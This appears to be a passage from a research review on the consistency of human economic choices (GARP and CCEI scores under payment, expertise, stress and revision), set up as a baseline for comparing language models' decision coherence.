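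No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to paid and unpaid budget choices and reported their GARP scores. The supermarket study by Chen and colleagues can't isolate the effect of real money, because although shoppers pay in full for every purchase, a supermarket differs from a laboratory in many ways besides the stakes.

### When only one answer in many counts

A GARP test needs many answers from each person, and experimenters rarely pay for all of them. Paying for every answer would be expensive, and it would let participants treat the rounds as one large portfolio, offsetting a risk in one with caution in another. Experimenters usually pay for one answer, drawn at random at the end. Those with large samples often save more money by paying only some participants. Janas and colleagues paid one in ten. In the American sample that Chen and colleagues compared with GPT-3.5,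 any one answer had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being paid.

In theory, this need not distort the answers. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy showed that people will answer truthfully if improving one prize in a lottery always makes them like the lottery more. But a careful answer takes the same effort however unlikely it is to count, while its expected reward shrinks with that chance.

Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, measured the difference that real money makes. They recruited 1,003 Americans online, who answered 24 questions and then one of those questions again. Participants knew from the start that either the first part or the last question would determine their bonus, with equal probability. Each of the first 24 answers therefore had a 1 in 48 chance of counting. Before the last question, the researchers told participants which part would pay. The last answer now determined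 the whole bonus for about half of them and had no effect on it for the rest.

| Question, and the answer counted | Unpaid | 1 in 48 chance of payment | Certain payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for sure or an 80% chance of $7: chose $5 | 82% | 82% | 84% |
| 25% chance of $5 or 20% chance of $7, described in two stages: chose $5 | 71% | 74% | 69% |
| The same odds, described in one stage: chose $5 | 45% | 54% | 75% |
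| Which of two pictures has more black dots: correct | 49% | 61% | 84% |

Payment made no detectable difference on the first two questions. Unpaid participants did no better than chance on the dots. A correct answer paid $5 more than a wrong one, but with a 1 in 48 chance of payment, that was worth about 10 cents on average. Participants spent a median of 20 seconds on the dots at those odds and 57 seconds when payment was certain.

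The middle rows are the most relevant to coherence because they describe the same gambles in different ways. In the two-stage version, a first draw decides whether the participant gets anything, and a second decides the prize. With a 1-in-48 chance of payment, 74 per cent chose the safer gamble in the two-stage version and 54 per cent in the one-stage version. With certain payment, the figures were 69 and 75 per cent, a smaller gap that is within the margin of error. The figures were also similar, at 60 and 64 per cent, in a separate group of 490 people who each answered only one question, with payment certain. The wording of the gamble seems to have mattered much less when the answer was sure to count. These figures compare different groups of people, though, so they don't show how many individuals would have contradicted themselves.

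Individual answers are available for the independence axiom. With a 1-in-48 chance of payment, 59 per cent of people chose either the safer option on both the first question and the one-stage question or the riskier option on both. Calford and Chakraborty estimate that this share rises to 69 per cent when payment for the one-stage answer is certain.

This ten-point rise calls for some caution because when most people choose the safer option in both questions, many people's two answers will match even if they are unrelated. Given the shares who chose the safer option, unrelated answers would match about 54 per cent of the time when people had a 1-in-48 chance of being paid and 66 per cent when payment was certain. Nearly all of the rise therefore comes from the change in how people answered the one-stage question. People may have become more cautious, but their answers more likely became less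 noisy. Unpaid answers to this question were close to an even split, as they were for the dots, and payment did not make people more cautious on the first question.

These results also cast doubt on experiments that find no effect of payment. On the one-stage question, the difference between no payment and a 1-in-48 chance of payment was not statistically significant, so a researcher who compared only these two conditions might have concluded that money did not matter. Hackethal and colleagues also compared no payment with a small chance of payment, in their case a 1-in-40 chance that any given choice on a list of ten would count. Yet payment made two of their three groups more cautious on that list, so even those odds had some influence.

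The unpaid condition in Calford and Chakraborty's experiment may also exaggerate how much hypothetical stakes harm people's choices. Those participants had just learned how much they had earned and that the last question could not add to it. Someone who agrees to a flat fee at the start may feel more obliged to take the questions seriously.

### What a non-significant difference can rule out

Fitzgerald's first objection to the way researchers use these null results is that a difference that does not reach significance may still be large enough to matter. Showing that two conditions are practically the same requires an equivalence test, which sets the largest difference that would count as negligible and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. One experiment passed such a test for the number of safe choices people make on Holt and Laury's list. But that number measures caution,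 and no comparable test seems to exist for contradictions.

The second objection is that payment can alter the effect of another change in an experiment even when it does not alter the average. In the GPT-3.5 comparison, for example, rewording the prices lowered people's average CCEI by 0.027. Suppose unpaid people matched paid people with the standard wording, but scored 0.03 lower than paid people with the reworded prices because they didn't bother to work the prices out. A researcher who tested payment only with the standard wording would find no effect, stop paying participants, and then report that rewording lowered people's average CCEI by 0.057.

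In Fitzgerald's notation, D is 1 for the reworded format and 0 otherwise, and S is 1 when stakes are hypothetical and 0 when they are real. A person's score is then

score = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃DS + noise.

The average effect of removing payment is β₂ plus β₃ times the share of people who saw the reworded format. The error in the estimated effect of rewording is β₃ alone, which is −0.03 in this example. An experiment that varies only payment cannot isolate β₃. If β₂ and β₃ have opposite signs, the average effect can be zero while the error is large.

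Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both payment and another factor. In one, people divided €5 with a stranger, and hypothetical stakes raised the share they gave by over nine percentage points. The researchers also varied whether the money started in the giver's envelope or the recipient's. Hypothetical stakes seemed to change the effect of the starting envelope by even more, in the opposite direction, but the estimate was imprecise. In the other two experiments, on yogurt purchases and the influence of an arbitrary number on people's estimates, the corresponding changes were smaller and not significantly different from zero. The algebra is sound, but these experiments don't show that large hidden interactions are common.

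How much this matters depends on how researchers use the human score. Fitzgerald accepts that the average difference between paid and unpaid groups is the right measure when the aim is to find an average. A human CCEI set beside a model's is such an average, so the second objection does not apply to it. That objection does apply to claims about differences, such as the claim that people lose less consistency than a model when the prices are reworded, or that one group of people is more consistent than another. The first objection applies in both cases.

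Fitzgerald's measure of noise, the spread of answers across participants, is also a poor guide to coherence. In the yogurt experiment, hypothetical stakes made people 18 percentage points more likely to say they would buy. The spread fell because more people gave the same answer, not because each person chose more consistently. The same problem affects some of the older evidence that payment reduces noise. A 1993 survey by Vernon Smith and James Walker found that real stakes brought answers closer to what theory predicted in nearly all of 31 studies. But these studies measure noise in different ways and typically give no margin of error for the change.

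### How far payment could move a human score

Nobody seems to have measured how payment affects the CCEI, so the effect has to be estimated from other tasks. One way is to assume that everyone who switches back and forth on Holt and Laury's list would choose at random in a budget task. This probably overstates the effect, because a person who slips once on the list may choose sensibly elsewhere. On the budgets that Chen and colleagues gave their American sample, random choosers have an average CCEI of about 0.72, and people scored 0.980 on risk. Each additional percentage point of random choosers would therefore lower the human average by about 0.0026.

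Even if removing payment had no effect on the private investors that Hackethal and colleagues observed, the margin of error allows for 6 points more contradictions, which would lower the average CCEI by about 0.016. In the extreme case, 12 points more would lower it by about 0.03, to roughly 0.95. A drop that large would matter in close comparisons, since GPT-3.5 scored only 0.018 higher than the Americans on risk. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored lower than the Americans at 0.953, would be about level with an unpaid group averaging 0.95.

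The Americans' choices on risk had only a tiny chance of counting, and a larger stake might have made them more careful. But it could not have raised their average score by more than 0.020, because the maximum is 1. The 1,182 people Choi and colleagues tested averaged 0.881, so they had more room to improve.

Removing payment, then, would probably lower the human average on the standard two-good test by no more than about 0.03, less than a third of the 0.099 gap between those two groups. The effect may be larger on tests that take more effort. Calford and Chakraborty's participants answered easy questions the same way with or without payment, but guaranteed payment moved their answers on the one-stage gamble by 30 percentage points.

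## Are experts more consistent than students or the general public?

Payment is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the two large human samples described so far. Differences between the participants may also have contributed. Choi and colleagues' sample, the lower-scoring of the two, averaged 0.881 and came from a household panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

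### Students, households and children

In a study published in 2007, Choi and an earlier team gave the same task to 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants averaged 0.954 on a harder test, with 50 budgets instead of 25. But they worked in a laboratory while the Dutch panel took part online, so youth and education may explain only part of the difference.

Comparisons within the panel are more informative because everyone did the same task. The table gives the differences from *Decisionmaking Quality* (Silverman, 2015), holding the other recorded characteristics constant.

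| Group, and comparison group | Difference in CCEI | Difference on a stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | -0.024 | -0.011 (not significant) |
| Aged 50 to 64, compared with under 35 | -0.052 | -0.077 |
| Aged 65 or over, compared with under 35 | -0.051 | -0.081 |
| High education, compared with low | +0.026 | +0.060 |
| Highest income band, compared with lowest | +0.033 | +0.017 (not significant) |

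The stricter test also catches choices that are consistent but plainly bad. Each account had an even chance of paying out, so anyone who put more points in the more expensive account could have bought a better gamble with the same budget. Someone who always puts every point in the same account makes this mistake whenever that account is the more expensive one, but never violates GARP. Choi and colleagues therefore added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped, and recalculated the CCEI. The average fell to 0.733, and the gap between people with high and low education more than doubled.

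Combined, the estimates imply that a man under 35 with high education and income would have a CCEI 0.135 higher than a woman aged 50 to 64 with low education and income. That is more than the gap between the American and Dutch averages. But the recorded characteristics together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in scores, so people with similar backgrounds often scored very differently. Education made no detectable difference in the American sample, or among the Chinese supermarket customers Chen and colleagues tested, who averaged 0.941 on a similar task.

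Even children make fairly consistent choices when the task is simple. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) reported on 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 economics undergraduates. Each participant chose a bundle of crisps and fruit juice from each of 11 short lists and received one of the chosen bundles. The researchers counted how many of the 11 choices were part of a contradiction.

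| Group | Average number of violations | Mean CCEI | No violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged about 7 | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Aged about 11 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Simulated random choosers | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

The simulated choosers in the last row picked each bundle as often as the participants had. Consistency improved clearly between ages 7 and 11, but the further change by age 21 was not statistically significant. Among the 11-year-olds, those with better mathematics scores had slightly fewer violations, but this link was not significant either.

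The seven-year-olds scored 0.93 on the CCEI and the Dutch adults 0.881, but this is weak evidence that the children were more consistent, because they had fewer, simpler choices and no risk to consider. The CCEI also barely reflects a large difference between the seven-year-olds and the undergraduates in the same experiment. The seven-year-olds scored only 0.01 lower, but about three-quarters of them contradicted themselves, compared with about a third of the undergraduates.

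### How screening raises a score

Before calculating average consistency, researchers often exclude participants who fail an attention check, such as an instruction to tick the third box, or a comprehension test on the task. These participants are more likely to answer almost at random, so excluding them usually raises the average, although no individual has become more consistent.

The spread of scores in the Dutch panel shows how large this effect could be. One person in ten had a CCEI of 0.676 or less. Excluding that tenth would raise the average from 0.881 to at least 0.904. Excluding the lowest quarter would raise it to at least 0.923, which would close at least two-fifths of the gap with the American sample, whose members had to answer comprehension questions. Real checks wouldn't exclude only the lowest scorers, so their effect would be smaller.

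Discarding individual answers can also raise a chooser's CCEI but never lower it, because removing a choice can eliminate contradictions but not create them. This applies to models too, including GPT-3.5, since the researchers discarded the irrelevant answers it gave at higher temperatures.

People who give invalid answers also tend to be less consistent in their valid ones. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants could leave part of their budget unspent. Most never did, but those who did also violated GARP many times in the choices where they spent the full budget. Excluding these people would therefore raise average consistency more than excluding only their invalid answers. In the Dutch study, the software accepted only points on the budget line, so participants could not give this kind of invalid answer.

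People also screen themselves by declining to take part or dropping out. Choi and colleagues statistically corrected for panel members who never logged in or quit partway, and the estimated differences between groups were almost unchanged. The correction assumes that how often someone answers the panel's other questionnaires is unrelated to their consistency. This is questionable, because conscientious people may both answer more questionnaires and choose more carefully.

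### Knowledge, practice and education

An expert may know how the test works, have practice with the kind of choice it involves, or have more education than most people. Each of these can affect a consistency score differently.

A consistency score can be meaningless if participants know the test. Harbaugh and colleagues first planned to compare the children with economics graduate students and faculty, who knew revealed preference theory. In interviews afterwards, these participants said they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they preferred. Most chose only crisps or only juice from each list because they knew this would satisfy GARP. The researchers replaced them with undergraduates who had not yet studied the theory. Language models' training data probably includes material about GARP, so a high score could reflect the same kind of knowledge.

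Professional traders have practice with gambles. In *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, Haigh and List (2005) tested students and traders from the Chicago Board of Trade for the Allais paradox, a switch between gambles that violates the independence axiom. Some people in both groups showed the pattern, but traders did so less often. This suggests that traders follow expected utility theory, a stricter standard than GARP, more closely than students do. In the payment experiment by Hackethal and colleagues, however, professional investors and students contradicted themselves about equally often.

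People who trade may also have been more consistent to begin with. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tried to separate the effect of trading from self-selection. At a shopping mall that hosted sports card shows, they gave 277 children and teenagers the crisps-and-juice test. Fewer than 30 per cent of the young card traders violated GARP, compared with nearly 70 per cent of those just visiting the mall.

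The researchers then gave some of the non-traders about $25 worth of cards to encourage them to trade, choosing the recipients by the hour of their visit. Seven months later, those who had received cards and traded averaged 2.85 violations on a similar test with gum and chocolate bars, compared with 3.78 for those who had received no cards and had not traded. This difference was not significant, and only 104 of the original 277 participants came back. List and Millimet conclude from a fuller statistical analysis that trading makes people more consistent. The difference in averages fits that conclusion but is too imprecise to establish it.

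Physicians have far more education than most people, but no special practice at dividing money with strangers. Li, Casalino and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, asked 284 American physicians to do this while the price of giving varied. They chose more consistently than medical students or Yale law students; the law students had been the most consistent group in earlier experiments of this kind.

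It is hard to say why. Medical knowledge is unlikely to help with the task. Age doesn't obviously explain the difference either, because older people were less consistent in the Dutch panel. Selection may have contributed, since the researchers recruited through the leaders of medical groups, about half of whom agreed to participate. The Yale comparison is also inexact because the law students divided money with a fellow student, while the physicians' partners came from the general public.

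### When experts judge the same case twice

The most direct test of a professional's consistency is to present the same case again after they have had time to forget their first answer. In a study by Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen, seven software professionals estimated how long 60 programming tasks would take. Six of the tasks appeared twice over three months, and the two estimates for the same task differed by 71 per cent on average. In a 2016 article on inconsistent decisions, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice. The correlation between their two sets of ratings was 0.61, out of a perfect 1.

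These results show that professionals can be inconsistent, but not whether they are more or less consistent than novices, because neither comparison includes a novice group.

The best-known evidence on inconsistent experts comes from noise audits, in which several professionals judge the same cases independently. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in their 2021 book *Noise*. When two underwriters priced the same policy, their quotes typically differed by 55 per cent of the average of the two. This figure measures disagreement between underwriters and doesn't show that any one of them was inconsistent. If one always charges $8,000 for a certain risk and another always charges $14,000, their quotes differ by about 55 per cent even though each underwriter is consistent.

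The book's account of American judges allows a rough estimate of how much of the variation might be inconsistency within one person. In a 1981 study, 208 federal judges each chose sentences for 16 hypothetical cases. The sentences for a given case had a standard deviation of about 3.4 years. Some judges were harsher than others across all the cases, which on its own would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.4 years. Variances, the squares of standard deviations, can be added, so the judges' overall harshness accounts for about half of the total:

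2.4² / 3.4² ≈ 0.5.

The other half includes both stable differences between judges, such as one being especially severe on fraud, and day-to-day changes in a judge's mood or attention. The study can't separate the two because each judge saw each case only once. Judges' inconsistency with themselves could therefore account for at most about half of the variance, and probably accounts for less.

Comparing a model's repeat consistency with the underwriters' 55 per cent means comparing one model's agreement with itself to different people's agreement with one another. Giving the same cases to several different models would be closer to a noise audit.

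### Do consistent people stay consistent in other tasks?

The best evidence that consistency is not a general trait comes from the supermarket study by Chen and colleagues. Its 1,055 participants scored almost the same on average in both settings, 0.941 in the token task and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the people who scored high in one were not those who scored high in the other. This suggests that researchers can't use one test to find consistent people who would serve as a standard for other tests.

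Chen and colleagues also checked whether each person's choices were too orderly to be plausibly random. By this standard, 77 per cent of participants were approximately rational in the token task, but 23 per cent were in the supermarket. People who passed in the token task were no more likely to pass in the supermarket (22.5 per cent) than those who had not (23.1 per cent).

Another 302 customers did three laboratory tasks. The correlation between their scores was 0.41 for the risk and social tasks, 0.31 for risk and food, and 0.25 for social and food. Even at 0.41, people's ranking on one task explains only about 17 per cent of the variation in their ranking on the other.

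Measurement error could hide a link between laboratory and supermarket scores. When Chen and colleagues compared customers' supermarket scores for two separate two-year periods, the correlations were only between 0.11 and 0.19. A score this unstable cannot predict anything else well. If both scores measured the same ability, their correlation should be roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. That is about 0.25, taking the reliability as 0.15 for the supermarket score and 0.41 for the laboratory score. With 1,055 people, a correlation that size would have been easy to detect. The study is therefore good evidence against a single ability behind both scores, but a weaker connection is still possible.

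Practice may matter more than general ability. Customers who shopped ten more days a month scored about 0.024 higher for consistency in the supermarket, but not significantly higher in the token task. People who did well on a short reasoning test were better at avoiding plainly worse gambles, but their supermarket scores were no higher. This doesn't prove that practice causes consistency, because frequent shoppers may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

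Scores in the token task may still reflect a skill that is useful outside the laboratory. In the Dutch panel, households whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, with income, education and other characteristics held constant. This is compatible with the supermarket result, because managing money over decades may require different skills from buying meat and vegetables. But evidence that physicians divide money consistently is not enough to make them a standard for consistent diagnosis, or for consistent choices in general.

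### Disability assessors and language models

In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave the same judgement task to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recruited the human participants in Poland, where boards of professionals decide who qualifies for disability support.

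Each professional read ten fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia. They rated each person's level of functioning from 1 to 5, then decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care because of a severely limited ability to live independently. The models judged 20 descriptions, two versions of each case, three times at their default temperature.

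Wodziński and colleagues expected people with lower functioning ratings to qualify for support more often. They found no significant relationship between the ratings and the number of people approved by either the professionals or the models, and concluded that both were inconsistent.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The analysis seems to compare assessors with one another by relating each assessor's ratings to the number of cases they approved. Suppose two assessors both approve the four people they rate lowest, but one rates everybody a point higher. Each assessor's decisions match their own ratings perfectly, yet ratings and the number of approvals are unrelated across the two. The samples were also small. With 35 professionals, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.33 to be significant.

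Functioning also differs from the need for care, since a child with severe dyslexia may function poorly at school without needing constant care. The physicians and psychologists gave similar functioning ratings, but the physicians approved an average of 3.7 cases out of ten and the psychologists 5.4. In interviews, most physicians defined "basic life needs" mainly as bodily needs and self-care, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. The models mostly used the narrower definition and approved support about as often as the physicians. Each profession may therefore have consistently applied a different standard.

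The researchers also tested whether irrelevant changes affected the judgements. They varied the order of the good and bad news in some descriptions and the facial expression in a photograph in others. Neither change significantly affected the professionals or the models, though the researchers acknowledge that the changes may have been too subtle.

The study provides no clear evidence that either group was more coherent. It can't show which group was more consistent when judging the same case again, because the professionals judged each case only once. It also can't show what expertise contributed, because it included no laypeople.

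### Who is an expert when there is no right answer?

Where answers can be checked, as with weather forecasts, an expert is someone who is right more often than others. No such check exists for choosing between crisps and juice, or for deciding what counts as a basic need, so researchers have to define expertise in some other way.

Researchers usually rely on credentials and experience instead, but the two can identify different people as experts. The professionals in the disability study had worked for an average of 13 years, yet some had never served on an assessment board. We also can't use credentials to decide whether the physicians' or the psychologists' idea of basic needs is better.

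The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed identifying experts from their judgements alone. Their index measures how much a person's judgements vary between different cases and divides this by how much they vary when the same case is repeated. A high score means that the person reliably distinguishes between cases, but someone who rated patients by the length of their surnames would also score well. Researchers who choose experts this way also cannot report the experts' consistency as a finding, because they selected for it.

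In a budget task, nobody knows a person's preferences better than that person, but they may not have worked them out yet. Chen and colleagues cite the economist Charles Plott's idea that people discover their preferences through reflection and practice. On this view, a novice has not yet learned what they want from an unfamiliar kind of choice, and a short practice session could do more than a degree to make them an expert. The supermarket customers' average CCEI rose from 0.967 over the first 11 rounds of the token task to 0.981 over the last 11.

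## Do people become more consistent when they have time to think?

The supermarket customers' scores rose by 0.014 within one session, although nobody had asked them to think harder. They may have got used to the task. To isolate the effect of deliberation, researchers have distracted people, put them under stress or time pressure, repeated the questions, and shown people their own contradictions. These methods change different things. A distraction takes up attention but leaves people free to take longer, while pointing out a contradiction gives them information they might never have found on their own.

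### Budget choices under load and stress

If careful thought keeps choices consistent, distracted people should contradict themselves more. Drichoutis and Nayga tested this in *Economic rationality under cognitive load* (2018) with 178 students in Athens. Each student divided points between two accounts on 60 budgets, as in the task from Choi and colleagues. Before each choice, the student saw a number for four seconds and had to recall it after choosing. The researchers randomly assigned 87 students to remember eight digits and 91 to remember one.

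Remembering the longer number did burden the students. In separate rounds of arithmetic, those remembering eight digits solved 39 per cent of multiplications such as 7 × 16, while those remembering one digit solved 56 per cent. Their budget choices were no less consistent, with an average CCEI of 0.939 with eight digits and 0.927 with one. After adjusting for the students' characteristics and decision times, any reduction in the CCEI from the heavier load that is within the margin of error is at most about 0.015.

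Drichoutis and Nayga also scored the same choices with another standard algorithm for the CCEI, which gave averages of 0.917 and 0.894. Switching algorithms lowered the averages by 0.022 and 0.033, more than the load plausibly could have. Researchers who compare people with a model should score both with the same software.

The students recalled all eight digits after only 37 per cent of their budget choices, so they may sometimes have stopped trying to remember the number and concentrated on the budget. But they recalled it no more often after clicking a button (34 per cent), and much less often after a multiplication (9 per cent). This suggests that dividing points takes little working memory, which would explain why the load did not make their choices less consistent. The budget choices also had no deadline, so students could make up for the distraction by taking longer. The journal version,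 Drichoutis and Nayga (2020), reports two experiments with a memory load.

An experiment at Tilburg University in the Netherlands used physical stress instead. Each of 100 participants held one hand in water for up to 90 seconds, with ice-cold water for 56 of them and warm water for the other 44. Twenty minutes later, when the stress hormone cortisol had risen by about half in the cold-water group, everyone made 50 budget choices. The average CCEI was 0.95 in the cold-water group and 0.94 in the warm-water group.

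The researchers then repeated the experiment with 104 new participants, who started choosing straight after the water. The stressed group was more consistent over the first 20 choices, but the groups did not differ significantly over all 50. Nobody had to hurry in either experiment, and participants in the first spent an average of 41 minutes on the task, or nearly 50 seconds per choice.

People's choices also often satisfied GARP despite lost sleep, alcohol or other drugs, according to studies cited in *No effect of glucocorticoid and noradrenergic activity on consistency in prosocial choice* (Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher, 2025). But mental load can change what people choose without making them violate GARP. When Dominiak and Duersch (2024) gave people simple choices during a memory task, the load affected their decisions about risky outcomes, but not whether they preferred more money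 to less.

### Deadlines and repeated questions

There is little direct evidence on how a deadline affects budget choices. In Athens, students who took longer over the budgets were no more consistent than the rest. But people may take longer when they find a choice difficult, so this doesn't show that time is useless. The Americans in the GPT-3.5 comparison took at most 18 seconds per choice and averaged 0.980 on risk, higher than the slower participants in Tilburg. However, they faced 25 budgets instead of 50, so they had fewer chances to contradict themselves.

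Asking people the same questions twice shows how consistent their answers are. In an experiment John Hey and Chris Orme published in 1994, 80 people answered 100 questions about pairs of gambles, then answered them again on another day. About a quarter of the answers changed. If every question were equally difficult, this would mean that people picked their usual favourite about 85 per cent of the time, since two answers would then differ with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.25.

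In an experiment published in 2001, Hey tested whether more practice would help by having 53 people answer the same 100 questions in each of five sessions. Some became more consistent as the sessions went on, but others did not. Repeating the questions therefore doesn't guarantee that people will become more consistent, at least when nobody points out how their answers have changed.

### Showing people their contradictions

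Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, violated the theory himself when he first answered the Allais paradox. When he saw the conflict, he changed his answer and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, would do the same.

The participants first saw rules for choosing between gambles, shown as diagrams. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. About 85 per cent accepted each of six standard rules. To catch people who would accept anything, the researchers mixed in reversed rules, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Only about 10 per cent accepted these.

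Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. People who had accepted a rule did not follow it more often. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not accepted it, and the difference was not significant.

Finally, the screen showed participants each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it, and explained which choices would have followed the rule. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Both the original and the revised answers could count for payment. The table shows what people did. The last column gives the share of cases in which people who had accepted the reversed rule changed their choices to fit it.

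| Rule | Cases | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Changed nothing | Changed choices to fit the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a rejected option doesn't change the choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| No preference cycles | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Same answer every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
| Never choose a plainly worse gamble | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |
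| Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third one doesn't change the choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both gambles share doesn't change the choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% of 124 |

The total depends heavily on which rules the researchers tested most. The first three rules are closest to coherence in the sense of having one stable ranking. Across all three, people corrected about 75 per cent of their violations and left about 17 per cent alone. For the other three, which concern how to treat chances, they corrected about 32 per cent and left 48 per cent.

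Some people probably left contradictions in place because they were tired of revising. Participants changed nothing in 31 per cent of cases the first time a given rule came up for revision and in 40 per cent the last time, though this rise could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, refusing a rule cost $1, so people accepted more rules and had more contradictions to review. The share rose from 33 to 65 per cent in that version.

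### Correction or compliance?

People who have just read that their choice conflicts with a rule may guess that the researcher wants them to change it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) remarks that such experiments involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to reduce this pressure by using neutral language and making it as easy for people to give up the rule as to change their choice.

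People changed their choices to fit the reversed rules in 20 per cent of cases, although these rules make no sense, which shows how much pressure or confusion remained. The figure for the standard rules was 47 per cent, so the appeal of the rules themselves might explain the 27-point difference. This estimate is rough because people who accept a reversed rule may be unusually confused or compliant. Among people who had accepted both versions of a rule, the figures were 40 per cent for the standard version and 19 per cent for the reversed one, so about half of the changes to fit the standard version might have happened regardless of its appeal.

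Compliance is a poor explanation of people's corrections for two of the rules. People corrected 66 per cent of their preference cycles but never changed their choices to create one, and the contrast is almost as strong for the rule about removing an option. People were no more willing to obey the standard rule about plainly worse gambles than the reversed one. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering mistakes* and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing an option. They conclude that people regard violations as mistakes only for that rule and the rule against cycles. The original experiment has just seven reversed cases for the rule about giving the same answer every time, too few to tell whether compliance explains those corrections.

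Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up also casts doubt on corrections made to fit the independence rule. It tested only that rule, on 500 college-educated Americans. Participants changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 31 per cent of cases, and to fit the reversed rule in 31 per cent as well.

Participants with below-average scores on a set of reasoning puzzles changed their choices in 36 per cent of cases and gave up the independence rule in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either, at 27 and 30 per cent. If people changed their choices because they had understood the rule, those who reason well should have done so most often. People who changed their choices also made their first click sooner, after 28 seconds compared with 41 for those who gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people who changed their choices may have cared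 more about the rule, or that some people use rules to help with difficult decisions. Neither explanation would show that they had wanted the revised choice all along.

Revised choices are therefore reasonable evidence of what people want when the contradiction is a cycle or depends on an irrelevant option. They are much weaker evidence when it breaks a rule about combining chances. Revision can also change people's tastes. When Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball let students reconsider hypothetical retirement investments, the new choices were more consistent on average but also less cautious.

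### Changing an answer on purpose

Some people deliberately give different answers to the same question. In a 2017 study, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people to choose between the same two gambles three times in a row, and told them in advance that the question would repeat. A large majority still changed their answer on at least one question, mainly when neither gamble was clearly better. Forgetting cannot explain these changes. Some participants also paid a small fee to let a coin decide.

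One possible reason is hedging. Suppose someone chooses three times between $5 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $7, and one of the three answers, picked at random, will count. Choosing the $5 twice and the gamble once gives a two-in-three chance of the sure $5 and a one-in-three chance of playing the gamble. A person who prefers this mixture to either option alone is getting what they want, but a repeat-consistency test records a change of answer.

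Some of the changed answers that Hey and Orme recorded may have been deliberate in this way, but it is hard to say how many. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 85 per cent of people accepted the rule of always giving the same answer, and they usually corrected themselves when they broke it, which suggests many changes are unwanted. But the experiment did not offer a mixture as an option, and Nielsen and Rehbeck say they cannot identify a preference for randomizing. A researcher who wants to treat changed answers as errors could first ask people whether they meant to vary them.

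### Guesses and stable errors

When questions have a right answer, asking them again can help separate guesses from settled mistakes. Suppose people get 100 two-option questions wrong and answer them again later. They would get about 50 wrong again if they had guessed every time, and nearly all 100 if every error came from a lasting misunderstanding. If they repeat 80 of the errors, and none of the original errors were slips, then about 60 were settled mistakes and 40 were guesses, half of which went wrong again.

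In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) used a retest like this for everyday reasoning. In one question, soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", but people often chose "warmer". In a first group of 142 people, average accuracy across all the questions was 71 per cent.

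Later in the session, a second group retried the questions they had got wrong, then had to write a short justification of each new answer. The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in the main text and 49 in the methods section. The correlation between accuracy on the first and second attempts was 0.60. People were 3.84 times as likely to get a question wrong on the second attempt if they had got it wrong on the first, though this figure is probably an odds ratio. They also wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

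These results suggest that many of the errors were not guesses. The 3.84 figure calls for some caution because, according to the paper, only wrongly answered questions came up again, which would leave no correct first answers for comparison. People who justify an answer afterward may also give a reason they thought of only when asked. Some of the errors may be reasonable readings of an odd question, since readers can naturally connect soup and a stove when a story mentions both.

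The experiment measures accuracy, so it can't show whether people became more coherent. Someone who answers "warmer" both times is perfectly consistent across repeats, whether or not that answer is right. The experiment does show that taking another look at a question doesn't remove every error.

### How much higher would a deliberate baseline be?

The answer depends on the measure and on what "deliberate" means. The table lists the comparisons that can be quantified. The last row is an estimate that assumes the 53 per cent of violations people did not correct remain unchanged.

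| Measure | First or hindered answers | Later or unhindered answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI, memory load | 0.939 | 0.927 | -0.012 (not significant) |
| CCEI, stress | 0.95 | 0.94 | -0.01 (not significant) |
| CCEI, first and last 11 rounds in the supermarket study | 0.967 | 0.981 | +0.014 |
| Choices that follow a rule the person accepted | 70% | about 84% | about +14 points |

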